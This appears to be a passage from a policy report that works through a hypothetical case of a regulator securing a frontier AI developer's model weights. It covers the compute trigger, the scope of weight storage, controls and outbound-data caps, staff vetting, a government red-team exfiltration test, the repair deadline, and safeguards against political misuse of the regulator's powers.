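| Remedy | CMMC's repair plans and DORA's daily penalties | CMMC's point values, and DORA's inability to fine poor security | With changes: fine the weakness itself |

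FedRAMP's agency sponsors, assessors whom the developer chooses and pays, and the loss of government contracts as a punishment should all stay behind.

**Trigger.** In January, the developer notifies the regulator because the planned run exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is deliberately low because a notice takes little effort. Basic duties at about SL3 start the same day. The regulator then decides whether to impose stricter duties, based on the developer's spending, the abilities of its last model and, once training starts, tests of early checkpoints. None of this depends on a sale or release, which fits the argument in The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* that unreleased models are the real risk.

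**Scope.** The developer now lists every place that holds weights and finds 14. Several are checkpoint storage systems that its engineers had considered backups. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that existing standards do not cover checkpoint systems well enough. It also identifies the management network as a risk, which administrators use to restart servers remotely and update their low-level software. An intruder there could take over a whole cluster. The checkpoint systems and the management network belong in scope, as do the two cloud hosts, which the regulator examines directly. The developer deletes or merges copies of the weights until six locations remain.

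**Controls.** The developer starts with the FedRAMP High controls and adds others for AI, including two-person approval for copying weights and a fixed limit on outgoing data. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends much the same approach, and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) names comparable baselines. The model takes up one terabyte, which counts as 100 gigabytes under RAND's rule. A yearly cap of 5 percent of that amount lets the research systems send out 5 gigabytes, or about 14 megabytes a day. Copies that serve customers send out far more text and need a separate design, such as RAND's sealed device.

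The developer has 18 months to reach SL4 and must design any new data center so that it could later reach SL5. During that time a capable state could probably still break in, but requiring SL4 from the first day would only result in a waiver.

**People.** All 120 employees with access to the weights, including 45 foreign nationals, go through the same tailored investigation. While they wait for the results, they work through an interface that cannot return the weights, so a backlog at DCSA slows their work without stopping it. The regulator also reviews the developer's investors and asks one investor to give up its right to technical briefings.

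**Testing.** In November, a government team tries to steal a dummy file the size of the real weights. The team also tests what a rogue employee could do with an ordinary login, as Nevo proposed. After five weeks, the team gets into the management network and sends the file out over a maintenance connection.

Nevo would repeat such exercises every quarter, which might be hard to staff. One government team spent eight months testing a single federal agency, according to Mitch and colleagues, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months. If each test took eight months, testing six developers every quarter would require 16 teams. Giving each developer one eight-month test a year would require four, and shorter tests could fill the gaps. Even four teams may be hard to staff, because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost red-team staff in 2025. The Institute for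 Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring in outside AI experts during a crisis, so the regulator would have to recruit them well in advance. The research centers could lend some staff.

Developers may also resist letting government hackers into their networks. RAND suggests starting with joint exercises, in which the company's defenders watch the attack. These would build trust, but the company would still need an unannounced test to find out whether anyone would notice an intruder.

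**Evidence.** A meter on the research systems' outgoing connection reported about 6 megabytes a day throughout the attack, well within the limit. The reading was accurate, but the file left through the maintenance connection, which the meter did not cover. The regulator adds that connection to the daily measurements and asks the other developers to check theirs. Without the live test, the gap could have gone unnoticed for years.

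**Remedy.** The regulator calls this a critical failure and gives the developer 30 days to fix it, the example deadline in SAFE-AI. Until then, the developer may not copy the weights or move them to new sites. As under CMMC, the developer can postpone fixing minor gaps but not serious ones. It closes the maintenance connection within hours, but the manufacturer needs three months to replace the servers' faulty software, and the developer cannot easily switch because there are few suppliers.

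The regulator accepts a temporary measure in which the developer disconnects the management network and pairs of vetted technicians do the work by hand at the servers. This is slow and expensive, which gives the developer a reason to keep pressing the manufacturer. If the developer had refused, a daily fine would have started on day 31, and the regulator could have stopped the next training run. The case closes only if the developer passes a retest in March. A promise to finish soon would not extend the deadline, although such a promise did in effect extend it for Microsoft's GCC High.

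A regulator that can stop training could also use that power to punish a company for its politics. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says that volatile politics in Washington is "anything but reassuring" to AI labs, and DoD's treatment of Anthropic explains why. A developer that feared such treatment would be slower to report its own weaknesses. Congress could reduce that fear by letting the regulator act only on security failures, requiring written reasons for every order and giving developers a fast appeal to a court whose judges and staff hold security clearances. SAFE-AI's five-member board would help only if its members had fixed terms and the president could not fire them over an unwelcome decision.
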